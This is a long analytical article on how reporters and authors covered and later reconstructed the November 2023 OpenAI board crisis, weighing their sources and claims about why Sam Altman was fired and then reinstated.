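# How journalists and authors reconstructed the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

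## The five days and the reporters who covered them live

The OpenAI board crisis was a five-day struggle in November 2023 over who would run OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, gave one vague reason, and agreed on 21 November to take him back. The directors who had fired him said very little for months afterwards. Most of what the public first learned about their reasons came from journalists, most of whom relied on anonymous sources.

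A group that included Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match a human at unfamiliar tasks, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, and Microsoft eventually committed $13 billion, but the nonprofit's board kept control of both entities. Departures in 2023 shrank the board from nine members to six. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president and chairman Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner of a Georgetown University think tank, and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. When it announced Altman's removal, OpenAI (2023) noted that the independent directors held no shares in the company.

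On 16 November Sutskever and the independent directors voted on a video call to dismiss Altman. They told him around noon the next day. In a public statement they accused him of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit. Talks about Altman's return continued over the weekend but broke down on Sunday 19 November, when the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Just before midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new lab. By Monday morning more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Under a deal reached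 on 21 November, Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and accepted an independent investigation. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left.

Much of that sequence comes from a reconstruction, a long article written afterward that retells events in order, based on many interviews. The New York Times published it that December, and the Star-Advertiser also ran it as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. Reporters working during the five days had far less information.

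### Who was talking

The directors kept quiet because OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised them to limit what they said about the removal. On the afternoon of the firing, they told about 15 OpenAI executives that Altman had lied to the board, but said that for legal reasons they could not elaborate. When Nadella phoned D'Angelo to ask whether there was anything nefarious, D'Angelo answered "No" and spoke only in generalities. Murati, whom the board had just promoted, could not explain the decision to Nadella either. Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to the newsletter item *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. A reporter who reached half of OpenAI's senior staff that weekend could therefore hear from honest people that there was no good reason for the firing, because nobody had given them one.

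Altman's friends spoke openly. Brockman gave his version on the record within hours, and O'Brien (2023) reported it for the Associated Press the next morning in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist close to Altman, said Silicon Valley had not seen such a board coup since Apple pushed out Steve Jobs in 1985, and Fortune (2023) built an article around the comparison. By Saturday more than two dozen supporters were at Altman's house, lobbying for his return. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, had been advising him since Friday. Altman later wrote a blog post, covered by Rogelberg (2025), that credited Chesky and Conway with helping to save the company.

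The word "coup" shows how a one-sided supply of quotes can shape coverage for months. An employee shouted it at the directors on the first afternoon. Six months later, Fortune (2024) still introduced Toner as a ringleader of the coup and one of its four "plotters". But OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove a director without warning, so the four had the power to act as they did, whether or not they used it well.

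Most of the live coverage relied on background sources, people who talk on condition that the reporter withholds their names. The reporter knows who is speaking and can allow for their motives, but a reader who sees only "a person familiar with the matter" can't. Having several sources helps less than one would hope, because they could all have come from the same group, such as the people in Altman's kitchen. The live coverage was quite good on what was happening but poor on why it had happened. Dozens of people knew whether talks were going on, and reporters found that out quickly. Only four people knew at first hand why they had voted to fire Altman, and a lawyer was telling them to say little.

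### Kara Swisher

Kara Swisher, the most visible of the live reporters, worked without a newsroom. She had covered the technology industry since the 1990s and co-founded the news site Recode, but by 2023 she mostly hosted podcasts. She posted what she heard directly on X and Threads.

Her posts from the night of 17 November offered an explanation when the company had given almost none. Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* collected some of them. Her sources said that the company's profit-driven direction under Altman and the speed of development had put him at odds with the side of the nonprofit that wanted more caution. They described DevDay, the developer conference of 6 November, as a breaking point. She was also early to report that Sutskever was central to the removal. On the morning of 20 November she was among the first to post the employee letter, which by her count then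 had 505 signatures.

Later accounts confirmed the live reports about Sutskever's role and the letter, which gained another 200 names within hours. They partly confirmed the reported split over profit and caution. Two people familiar with the directors' thinking later told the Times that some directors worried that ChatGPT's success was at odds with safe AI. The Times reconstruction leaves out DevDay and dates the quarrels that led to the vote to September and October. Swisher's prediction that Altman would "have a new company up by Monday" was wrong, though it probably reflected real talk on the Friday. Altman considered a start-up until Chesky and Conway urged him to fight for his old job.

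Swisher's judgment of the directors has held up less well than her facts. Disconnect's *Kara Swisher's story about Sam Altman is falling apart* recounts that during the crisis she called them "incompetent" on CNN and argued for their resignation. That 2024 critique, by the technology writer Paris Marx, accuses her of passing along Altman's version and dismissing reports that he was manipulative as typical of a Silicon Valley chief executive. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, quotes her post that "a clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery" and argues that she should have disclosed her friendship with Altman and stayed off the story. Marcus had a personal grievance, since Swisher had blocked him on X over this argument. Both critics wrote after Toner had given a long public account of what she called Altman's lies to the board,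 which only a small circle of people knew about in November 2023. Still, dishonesty was the one charge the board had stated, and a reporter could have left open whether it was true.

Sam Altman interviewed Swisher on stage in San Francisco on 7 March 2024, and she explained how she had covered the crisis. In the transcript, City Arts & Lectures' *Kara Swisher in the hot seat!* (2024), she says that "pretty much everybody" was calling her. She says she started posting because people who should have known better were repeating false rumours about Altman's private life, which she considered anti-gay and which she checked and rebutted. Altman had promised to call her back but did so only once things had settled. Someone on the other side told her that humanity was doomed if she didn't help stop him. Altman asked, perhaps jokingly, which board member had said this, and she refused to tell him.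 She thought the crisis was "just a power struggle" on a board that had become too small and lost its balance. She later released the conversation on her podcast, On with Kara Swisher, as *How did Kara Scoop OpenAI, and More on Burn Book*.

The New Yorker reported in April 2026, in a long investigation of Altman, that one of the callers was Chesky, who had passed criticism of the board to Swisher during the crisis. It was not improper for her to take a call from an interested party, but followers who read that the board was a shambles could not know that she was hearing from a man helping to run the campaign against it. On 14 April 2026, the interviewer in Newcomer's podcast episode *Kara Swisher* (2026) brought up whether she had been too close to Altman. Two of the later chapters are titled "Sam Is a Pleaser. It Became Manipulation." and "The OpenAI Board Got Out of Whack", so she seems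 to have become more critical of Altman and not much less critical of the directors.

### Scoops with a short life

Reporters at The Verge, Bloomberg, The Information and Semafor competed mainly to report what would happen next. On Saturday 18 November The Verge reported, from multiple people familiar with the matter, that the board was discussing Altman's return. *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO*, a Reuters brief by Kaur (2023), repeated the report. It was correct, as D'Angelo and McCauley had phoned Altman just before eight that morning to ask for help in steadying the company, and the board was soon considering taking him back. The Verge's further report that the directors had agreed in principle to resign seems less reliable. In the Times reconstruction, they were open to Altman's return only if both sides could agree on new board members, which they never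 did that weekend. That same Saturday evening, Fortune (2023) was still reporting that the cause of the firing was unclear.

On Sunday, Bloomberg reported that Murati planned to rehire Altman and Brockman. A few hours later, The Information reported that Altman would not return and that Shear would take over. Capital Brief's *Altman will not return to OpenAI, Emmett Shear to be interim CEO* includes both reports in one running item, with the newer on top. Fortune's *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) had the new appointment in its headline at 11:55 p.m. Eastern time, but the photo caption still had Murati planning to bring Altman back.

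Bloomberg's report was probably true when it appeared. Murati did want Altman back, but the board could replace her and did. The Information had a better source. *Sam Altman will not return as CEO of OpenAI* (Kaur, 2023), a Reuters story, noted that The Information's report rested on what Sutskever, a named director, had just told the staff. GDN Online relayed that distraught employees "streamed out" of the headquarters afterwards. The news about Shear was correct, but the flat statement that Altman would not return held for only two days. On Monday, when much of the press was treating his move to Microsoft as settled, The Verge reported that he still meant to go back to OpenAI, and on Tuesday night it reported his reinstatement.

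On 18 November, Semafor reported that Microsoft had so far delivered only a fraction of the $10 billion it had pledged that year, and that much of the investment was computing time rather than cash. This reporting remained useful after the crisis because it helped explain why the board might lose. OpenAI could not run without money and machines that Microsoft had yet to deliver. The report did not address why the board had acted.

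### Working from public facts

Several newsletter writers with large followings relied on few or no confidential sources and reasoned from the corporate structure and published reports. On 20 November, Matt Levine, who writes on finance for Bloomberg, considered who controlled OpenAI. The nonprofit board had formal control, but Levine argued that a board that needs investors' money and employees' labour can in practice do only what those people will accept. The letter with 700 signatures, which came out the same day, supported his argument.

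Ben Thompson, who writes the technology strategy newsletter Stratechery, blamed OpenAI's nonprofit structure and concluded that Microsoft had in effect acquired the company for nothing, since it already had a licence to the technology and was now getting the people. That was a sound inference from Sunday night's announcement, but by Tuesday night Altman was back at OpenAI and the staff had stayed.

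Casey Newton knew Toner, one of the directors, a little. In Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, he recalls once asking her whether she would really use her power to halt the company's work on artificial general intelligence. She demurred, and when he emailed her during the crisis, she declined to comment. Newton thought the board had effectively ended OpenAI as people knew it and had failed the institution, but he allowed that the directors might have had a point.

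Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, first compiled a long list of what was known and how certain it was, then argued on 22 November that the crisis was a fight for control of the board. In his account, Altman had tried to push Toner out, which would have left him with a board he could steer, and the other directors acted first. Of the four writers, Mowshowitz came closest on the cause. According to the Times reconstruction, Altman told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner gone, which McCauley called "absolutely false", and some of them concluded that he was playing them off against each other. An OpenAI spokesperson said Altman remembered those conversations quite differently.

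### The safety explanations

Many early accounts explained the firing by what the directors believed about AI. The most convenient label was effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and has devoted much of both to reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI. The Times placed Toner in that community. Her think tank and the RAND Corporation, where McCauley was an adjunct scientist, had both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement. The label fit D'Angelo and Sutskever much less well, and there was no majority without their votes. Swisher preferred "decelerationists". Both labels recast a complaint about Altman's honesty as a conflict over beliefs.

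The best-sourced version of the clash appeared on 19 November in The Atlantic, where Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel drew on conversations with ten current and former OpenAI employees. They traced the crisis to a rift between staff who wanted to build and sell products and staff who feared what the company was building, and they argued that the success of ChatGPT had widened it. They also cited a 2019 email in which Altman described the company's factions as "tribes". Hao later expanded the story considerably in a book. The article was well founded as a portrait of the company, but it did not establish that the rift caused the firing. Its sources could describe the mood among employees, but the vote took place on a private call among four directors.

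Two senior executives were already denying that safety was the reason for Altman's removal. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote in an internal memo that the cause was a "breakdown in communications between Sam Altman and the board", not malfeasance or anything to do with the company's safety practices. Axios obtained the memo, and the blog mjtsai (2023) quotes it in a roundup of that weekend's reporting. Shear wrote on X that he had checked before taking the job and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Neither man had taken part in the vote, so both were repeating what the directors had chosen to tell them. Their account fits the board's own statement, which mentions candour but not dangerous technology.

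On 22 November, the day after the deal, Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, that several staff researchers had warned the board by letter of a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Two people familiar with the matter called the letter and the algorithm a key development ahead of the firing. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI acknowledged a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-star", in an internal email after Reuters contacted the company. Some staff thought it might be a breakthrough. It could reportedly pass basic mathematical tests, which interested researchers because it suggested reasoning and not just the prediction of likely text.

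The story had spread widely by the next morning. Hetzner (2023) wrote in Fortune that a breakthrough might have contributed to the ouster. The evidence was thin, as Reuters had two anonymous sources and had not seen the letter. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* reported that a source had told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that the letter therefore played no part in the firing. The Information reported separately on the research breakthrough, but not on the letter.

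The wording of the Reuters story also changed. In what looks like the earlier text, the researchers "sent" the board a letter. In Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), as a Malaysian paper ran it, they "wrote" one, which would be true even if the board never received it. The story's web address preserves a stronger claim than either version, that the letter "precipitated" the ouster.

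Q* was real, and Reuters reported in 2024 that the work had continued under the name Strawberry. There is much less evidence that the letter played a part in the firing. When Toner gave her reasons in May 2024, she said, among other things, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that it had received inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes, and that Altman had campaigned to remove her. Marx and Marcus both searched her interview for evidence against Altman, and neither mentions a letter about Q*.

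## Newspaper and magazine reconstructions, November 2023 to May 2024

The Wall Street Journal finished a reconstruction before the crisis was resolved. For *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman’s Wild Ouster From OpenAI* (2023), Keach Hagey, Deepa Seetharaman and Berber Jin interviewed more than a dozen OpenAI insiders and people close to the events. Their story ends around the evening of 20 November, when Altman appeared to be going to Microsoft and the two sides were still talking.

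The three reporters had excellent access to the executives' side. The board gave the leadership team talking points that explained no more than its public statement did. At a staff meeting that Friday afternoon, an employee asked whether staff would ever find out what Altman had done, and Sutskever said "No." The executives then pressed the directors for about 40 minutes and got no examples. A few hours later, the directors told them that Altman had been so deft that they couldn't give a specific example. That detail makes the board look foolish, and it comes from people familiar with the executives, who themselves wanted the directors gone by then.

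Within days of Altman's firing, two explanations, lost trust and ideology, were in print, and each favored the side that gave it. People familiar with the directors' thinking described a slow loss of trust with no single incident behind it. By the end, the directors felt they had to double-check nearly everything Altman told them. They also worried about how his growing list of outside AI ventures might use OpenAI's technology. On Sunday night the board told staff in a memo that its decision was "not about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances". Altman blamed himself for managing the board badly and felt that people too worried about safety, and influenced by effective altruism, had taken it over.

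### The view from Microsoft

Charles Duhigg was finishing a New Yorker article on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI when the crisis broke out, according to the NextDraft newsletter item *An Open(AI) Marriage*. The investing site Equity Mates said the article showed how Microsoft experienced the drama, from the perspectives of Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

Reporting on Microsoft helped explain how Altman got his job back. The Journal reported that on the day of the firing, he and Nadella began working on a fallback in which Altman would bring his top researchers to a new division at Microsoft if they couldn't undo the firing. The New York Times dates Nadella's offer to the next day, Saturday. By Monday, Microsoft had equipped a floor of an office at its subsidiary LinkedIn with laptops and clusters of AI chips, though no OpenAI employees had moved in. A person familiar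 with Nadella's thinking told the Journal that he would rather have Altman back at OpenAI. Ben Thompson mistook the fallback for Microsoft's main plan when he concluded that week that the company had in effect acquired OpenAI for nothing.

People at Microsoft could say little about why the board had acted. Murati phoned Scott only minutes before the announcement, and D'Angelo told Nadella almost nothing. Duhigg still learned something about the boardroom. *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* (Bobrowsky, 2023), a December interview with Toner in the Journal, credited The New Yorker with having already reported parts of Altman's effort to remove her. Either Duhigg had sources outside Microsoft or people at the company had heard about the effort by then.

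### The quarrels before the vote

The fullest 2023 account of the whole crisis was the December Times article by Tripp Mickle, Cade Metz, Mike Isaac and Karen Weise, which the Star-Advertiser also ran. They drew on interviews with more than 25 people and evidently had sources in both camps. They reported that a frightened employee woke D'Angelo at 4:30 a.m. on 20 November to tell him that the company would collapse unless he left the board within half an hour. They also quoted a text Conway sent Altman after the crisis, urging him to get his name cleared, and Altman's reply that the new board members "really want silence".

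None of the quarrels the reporters describe looks like a firing offence on its own. In September Altman met investors in the Middle East about a project to make AI chips, and three people told the Times that the board was concerned he wasn't sharing all his plans. The reporters do not identify anything specific he held back. He also disagreed with directors about who should fill the board's three empty seats. The board had equal numbers of insiders and outsiders, so these appointments could decide who controlled it.

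A think-tank paper caused the quarrel that drew the most attention. In October, Toner's employer, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published *Decoding Intentions*, which she co-wrote. *Decoding Intentions* discusses how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. One way is a costly signal, which CSET defines as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if they fail to follow through. The paper applies the idea to military AI, governments' promises about democratic AI, and companies' releases of language models.

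The passage that angered Altman concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. Toner and her co-authors wrote that this showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". The timing was awkward for an OpenAI director because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, had begun investigating the company's data collection.

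Altman phoned Toner and told her the paper "could cause problems". According to the Times, she replied that it was merely academic and offered to write the board an apology, which he accepted. He then emailed executives that he had reprimanded her and didn't feel he and Toner were "on the same page on the damage of all this". The Journal reported that she told the board she wished she had phrased things better. The paper mattered less to the directors than what Altman did next. He lobbied them one by one to remove her and, as they saw it, misrepresented a colleague's view in the process.

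In October Altman promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, which Sutskever took as a slight. Two people told the Times that Sutskever then told several directors he might quit, and that the board understood this as an ultimatum to choose between him and Altman. His lawyer said it was "categorically false" that he had threatened to quit. Both accounts could describe the same conversation, since Sutskever could have said he might leave without meaning it as a threat. But if he did give an ultimatum, the board's vote to remove Altman looks more like an attempt to keep Sutskever as chief scientist than a judgment on Altman.

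### "Consistent with the mission"

Both newspapers reported a remark by Toner but differ on its wording and timing. In the Times version, she made it on the Friday afternoon call with about 15 executives. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission," Toner replied, according to two people with knowledge of the meeting. The Journal's November article places the exchange over the weekend, when executives were telling directors that the firing could bring the company down, and quotes her as saying, "That would actually be consistent with the mission."

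Toner did not disown the remark when Bobrowsky interviewed her in December. She said she had been answering a lawyer for OpenAI, who claimed that the directors would breach their fiduciary duties (their legal duties to the organisation they served) if they did not resign immediately and the company fell apart. She took this as an "intimidation tactic". Her point was that the nonprofit's mission did not, by definition, require one company to survive.

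This correctly described OpenAI's structure, but it was a terrible thing to say to executives who feared for the company and had just asked for reasons and received none. Toner told Bobrowsky that the directors had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of safety concerns. She declined to say what he had done to lose their trust.

### Complaints from senior staff

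On 8 December Nitasha Tiku reported in The Washington Post that a small number of senior leaders had gone to the board that autumn with complaints about Altman. Until then, the public evidence had suggested that almost all of OpenAI's staff supported him, since more than 700 of them had signed the letter. According to the extracts in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Leaders Warned of Abusive Behavior before Sam Altman’s Firing* (2023), the leaders alleged that Altman had been psychologically abusive, had pitted employees against each other, and had created pockets of chaos and delay. Several employees said they feared retaliation. One told the board that Altman had turned hostile after hearing criticism and had undermined the employee on their own team.

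These complaints led the directors to review Altman's conduct. They weighed the devotion he inspired in parts of the company against the risk of losing leaders who found him toxic to deal with. Tiku's two sources, both familiar with the board's thinking, called the complaints a major factor in the firing. Her account of the complaints was therefore second-hand and came from the side that had acted on them. The word "abusive" came from the employees, not the directors.

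On 24 December the Journal published *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets*, based on interviews with dozens of people, including executives, engineers, investors and friends of Altman. It reported that in early October Sutskever had recommended to some fellow directors that they fire Altman, citing roughly 20 occasions on which he believed Altman had misled OpenAI executives. Sutskever was upset that Altman had promoted Jakub Pachocki to director of research. He presented this as part of Altman's long habit of setting employees against one another or promising the same responsibilities to two executives. Altman responded that he runs the company in a "dynamic" way and sometimes gives people leadership roles temporarily. Sutskever's lawyer said some of the accounts of his client's actions were inaccurate but did not specify which.

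The article also described a dispute between Altman and McCauley. Directors had regularly chatted with executives without telling Altman. During the pandemic, he told McCauley that he needed to know when the board spoke to employees, and some directors saw this as an attempt to limit their power. The dispute is one of the few incidents in the 2023 coverage that bears directly on whether the board could supervise him.

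Much of the rest of the article covers Altman's earlier jobs. Senior employees at Loopt, his first start-up, twice urged its board to fire him for what they called deceptive and chaotic behaviour. Altman did not recall any complaints beyond the usual annual review. In 2019 the leaders of Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran, asked him to resign after partners alleged that he was putting personal projects ahead of his duties. Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham said "fired" would be the wrong word, because Altman agreed at once. This history makes the complaints at OpenAI easier to believe, but it cannot show what he told OpenAI's directors.

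Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin covered the crisis again in early 2024 in *Artificial*, a Wall Street Journal podcast series whose fourth and last episode is about the firing. Luca Guadagnino's later film of the same name is a separate work. The podcast's order of events differs slightly from that of the December article, in which Sutskever recommends the firing at the outset. On the podcast, he brings his list to the board, other executives separately bring theirs, and only then does he conclude that Altman should go.

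The podcast also included a recorded interview with Toner, though she answered several questions with "pass". Asked why the board had fired Altman, she said that OpenAI's internal investigation was still under way, and noted that several outlets had reported "patterns of manipulative and power hungry behavior". Some of those reports relied on people familiar with the board's thinking, so they did not independently confirm the board's account, and listeners could not tell how much of the reporting came from the directors themselves.

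### Murati's memo

In March 2024 the Times named Mira Murati, OpenAI's CTO, as another executive who had complained about Altman. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024) summarises the story and adds her response. According to the Times's sources, Murati had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and had also taken her concerns to the board. They said she described Altman as winning colleagues' support for his decisions and undermining those who challenged him or took too long to decide. Sutskever had raised similar concerns, and the directors feared that if he and Murati left, other talented staff would follow.

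The same report covered the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Altman legally owned the fund despite its name, and some directors thought this put it outside the nonprofit's oversight. OpenAI described the arrangement as a temporary way to get the fund running, but Altman had owned it since late 2021.

Murati replied in a message to staff, which she also posted on X. She attributed the story to former directors and called it an effort "to scapegoat me with anonymous and misleading claims", words that Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* later quoted. She described her relationship with Altman as strong and productive, and said she had fought the board's actions "aggressively".

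Murati denied that she had wanted Altman fired or had supported the board when it fired him. But she confirmed that she had given him critical feedback and that, when the board asked what she thought of him, she had told the directors what she had already told him. Nothing in the March accounts rules out that she complained about Altman and was still appalled when he lost his job. According to an excerpt from Hagey's book, published in 2025 and discussed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, much of the board's information had come from her.

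### The WilmerHale summary

OpenAI's new board members hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, the same day Tiku's article appeared. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Reporters had far less access. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs, but not the report itself, and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

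WilmerHale found that the former directors' public statement of 17 November had accurately recounted their decision and reasons, that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that they had believed removing Altman would ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. But it concluded that they had acted in haste, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

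That last phrase falls short of an acquittal, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not require dismissal. The summary also does not establish whether Altman had misled anyone. WilmerHale's finding that the directors stated their reasons accurately means that they believed Altman had not been candid with them, but they could have been mistaken. WilmerHale evaluated issues that people had brought to the board and others it had found itself, but the summary does not describe any of them.

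The review's account of the board's motive nearly matches the directors' own. Like the board's memo of 19 November, it ruled out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development and OpenAI's finances. It also ruled out concerns about statements to investors, customers and business partners. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chairman, went further in a call with reporters. He said the review had concluded that the former board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). Those words are not in the written summary. Taylor also spoke of lost trust in both "Sam and Greg", whereas the summary describes a breakdown with Altman alone.

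### Toner's interview

After the investigation closed, Toner spoke to Bilawal Sidhu, the host of The TED AI Show, in an episode released on 28 May 2024. It was the first time a director who had voted to fire Altman publicly described specific conduct behind the decision. Besides the release of ChatGPT and the inaccurate accounts of safety processes, both mentioned above, she said Altman had not told the board that he owned the startup fund, even though he constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. She said that he could offer an innocent explanation for any single incident, but that after years of this, all four directors had concluded they could not believe what he told them.

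Toner also confirmed the core of Tiku's report. She said two executives had told the board, mostly in October 2023, that they could not trust Altman and did not think he would change. They had used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots and other documentation of him lying and manipulating people. She did not name the executives, but said they had since tried to play down what they told the board. Her account was stronger evidence than the Post's because she was a named witness to the conversations and described written material that might one day be produced, though she was also defending her own decision as a director.

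She also thought the press had overplayed the quarrel over her paper. By her account, Altman's campaign against her came in late October, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him, so it cannot have started those discussions. That fits the Journal's report that Sutskever made his case in early October. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported that she rejected the theory that a technical advance had frightened the board.

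Her claims about Altman's past were less well supported. She relied on press coverage to say that Y Combinator had fired him, a blunter claim than the Journal or Graham had made. Her explanation of the employee letter was partly first-hand and partly inference. She said people inside the company heard that either Altman would return immediately with a board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed, and that some who had had terrible experiences with him were afraid to object. Many were also about to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares.

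OpenAI replied that it was "disappointed that Miss Toner continues to revisit these issues" and cited WilmerHale's finding that safety, finances and statements to investors had not driven the decision (Fortune, 2024). This was a poor answer because Toner had said that the board fired Altman for dishonesty, which that finding does not contradict.

Toner had told Sidhu that she couldn't share all the examples. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she said she would probably never be able to convey her perspective fully to outsiders, partly because of confidentiality and partly because so much had depended on small details and on judgements about particular people.

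## Two books of 2025 and the film "Artificial"

Some of the examples that the directors had held back reached print in two books, both published on 20 May 2025. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal wrote *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman. It grew out of a profile she had co-written in 2023, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. Karen Hao, who had co-written The Atlantic's article during the crisis, wrote *Empire of AI*, partly a history of OpenAI and partly an attack on the industry around it.

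### The chain of causes in *The Optimist*

Hagey did more than 250 interviews, according to *OpenAI Saga Part 4*, a blog post that draws on her appearance on the podcast Hard Fork. Altman was reluctant and told her it was too early to tell OpenAI's story, but he eventually talked to her, as did his family and friends. The Economist's review of both books, *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, calls hers "the authorised version", though not a hagiography.

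The Journal published an excerpt about the firing, *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, in late March 2025. Hagey describes a board that was in trouble well before any executive complained to it. Toner and McCauley felt they lacked the technical knowledge to judge how risky OpenAI's models were, and the directors spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert should join them. Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025).

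Two early incidents involved the safety board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release. In winter 2022 Altman told the directors that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's next big model. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Toner asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the test at a six-hour meeting with the directors that followed. An employee told one of the independent directors about it in the hallway afterwards.

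Zvi Mowshowitz, in his post on the excerpt, writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. This is a stronger accusation than in the other summaries, where Microsoft broke the rule and Altman failed to report it. The failure to report was serious in itself for a board deciding whether it could rely on its chief executive.

In summer 2023 a director overheard talk about the OpenAI Startup Fund at a dinner party. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, the talk was apparently that OpenAI's investors weren't getting the profits. The directors asked questions for months before they learned that Altman personally owned the $175 million fund. Executives first called this a temporary tax arrangement and later said it had been the quickest way to set the fund up. Altman took no fees and no carried interest, the share of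 profits that a fund's manager normally keeps. The excerpt therefore contains little evidence that he enriched himself, but a good deal of evidence that the directors couldn't get a straight answer about a fund their own company had announced in 2021.

By then Altman had also promised both Sutskever and Pachocki, the researcher whose promotion upset Sutskever, that they could set the direction of research. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the company lost months of work as a result, and this was when Sutskever started looking for a way to replace Altman. By contrast, Al-Sibai writes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Sutskever had waited years for the right moment.

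Sutskever phoned Toner, which he rarely did, but wouldn't say what he thought and suggested that she talk to Murati. Murati told Toner that Brockman, who officially reported to Murati, went over her head to Altman whenever they disagreed. After Murati raised this with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she said she didn't intend to share her feedback with the board. Once Toner had spoken to Murati, Sutskever opened up to Toner and sent her his evidence in self-deleting emails. By then the other directors were so wary that they wondered whether Altman had sent him as a spy to test their loyalty.

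Hagey also offers a reason for the board's damaging silence. The directors thought they couldn't explain the firing without exposing Murati as a source. This is compatible with the lawyer's advice to say little, but, as Mowshowitz noticed, it doesn't explain why they didn't tell Murati herself. They made her interim chief executive without telling her why they had fired Altman. According to *OpenAI Saga Part 4*, she had expected them to find him an executive coach. Soon Murati, the source they were protecting, joined other executives in giving the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign. Otherwise, the executives said, the leadership team would quit.

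### Whether the excerpt settled the question

Casey Newton headed his Platformer column on the excerpt, *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*, with the remark that the book offered "the most thorough explanation to date", and asked whether it would have mattered if people had known at the time. Disclosure might not have saved the board. Nearly 800 employees stood to profit from a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion, and many would have wanted Altman back whatever he had told Toner about GPT-4. Still, the directors had several examples when Nadella, Shear and the executives all asked for one.

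Mowshowitz went further, arguing from the excerpt that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they were lying about what happened. He was not a neutral judge, since he thought Hagey had confirmed the account he published in November 2023. He also left out a third possibility, that the directors were sincere but had heard mostly one side. Murati was probably an important source for both the board and the article, as Mowshowitz himself guessed.

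Still, he had good reason to be impressed. Earlier reporting had described patterns of manipulation, which are hard to prove or disprove from outside. Hagey reported specific statements that could be checked, such as whether the safety board had approved three enhancements and who owned a fund. She also identified Sutskever as the director who heard from Altman that McCauley wanted Toner gone. Mowshowitz considers that lie alone sufficient grounds for dismissal.

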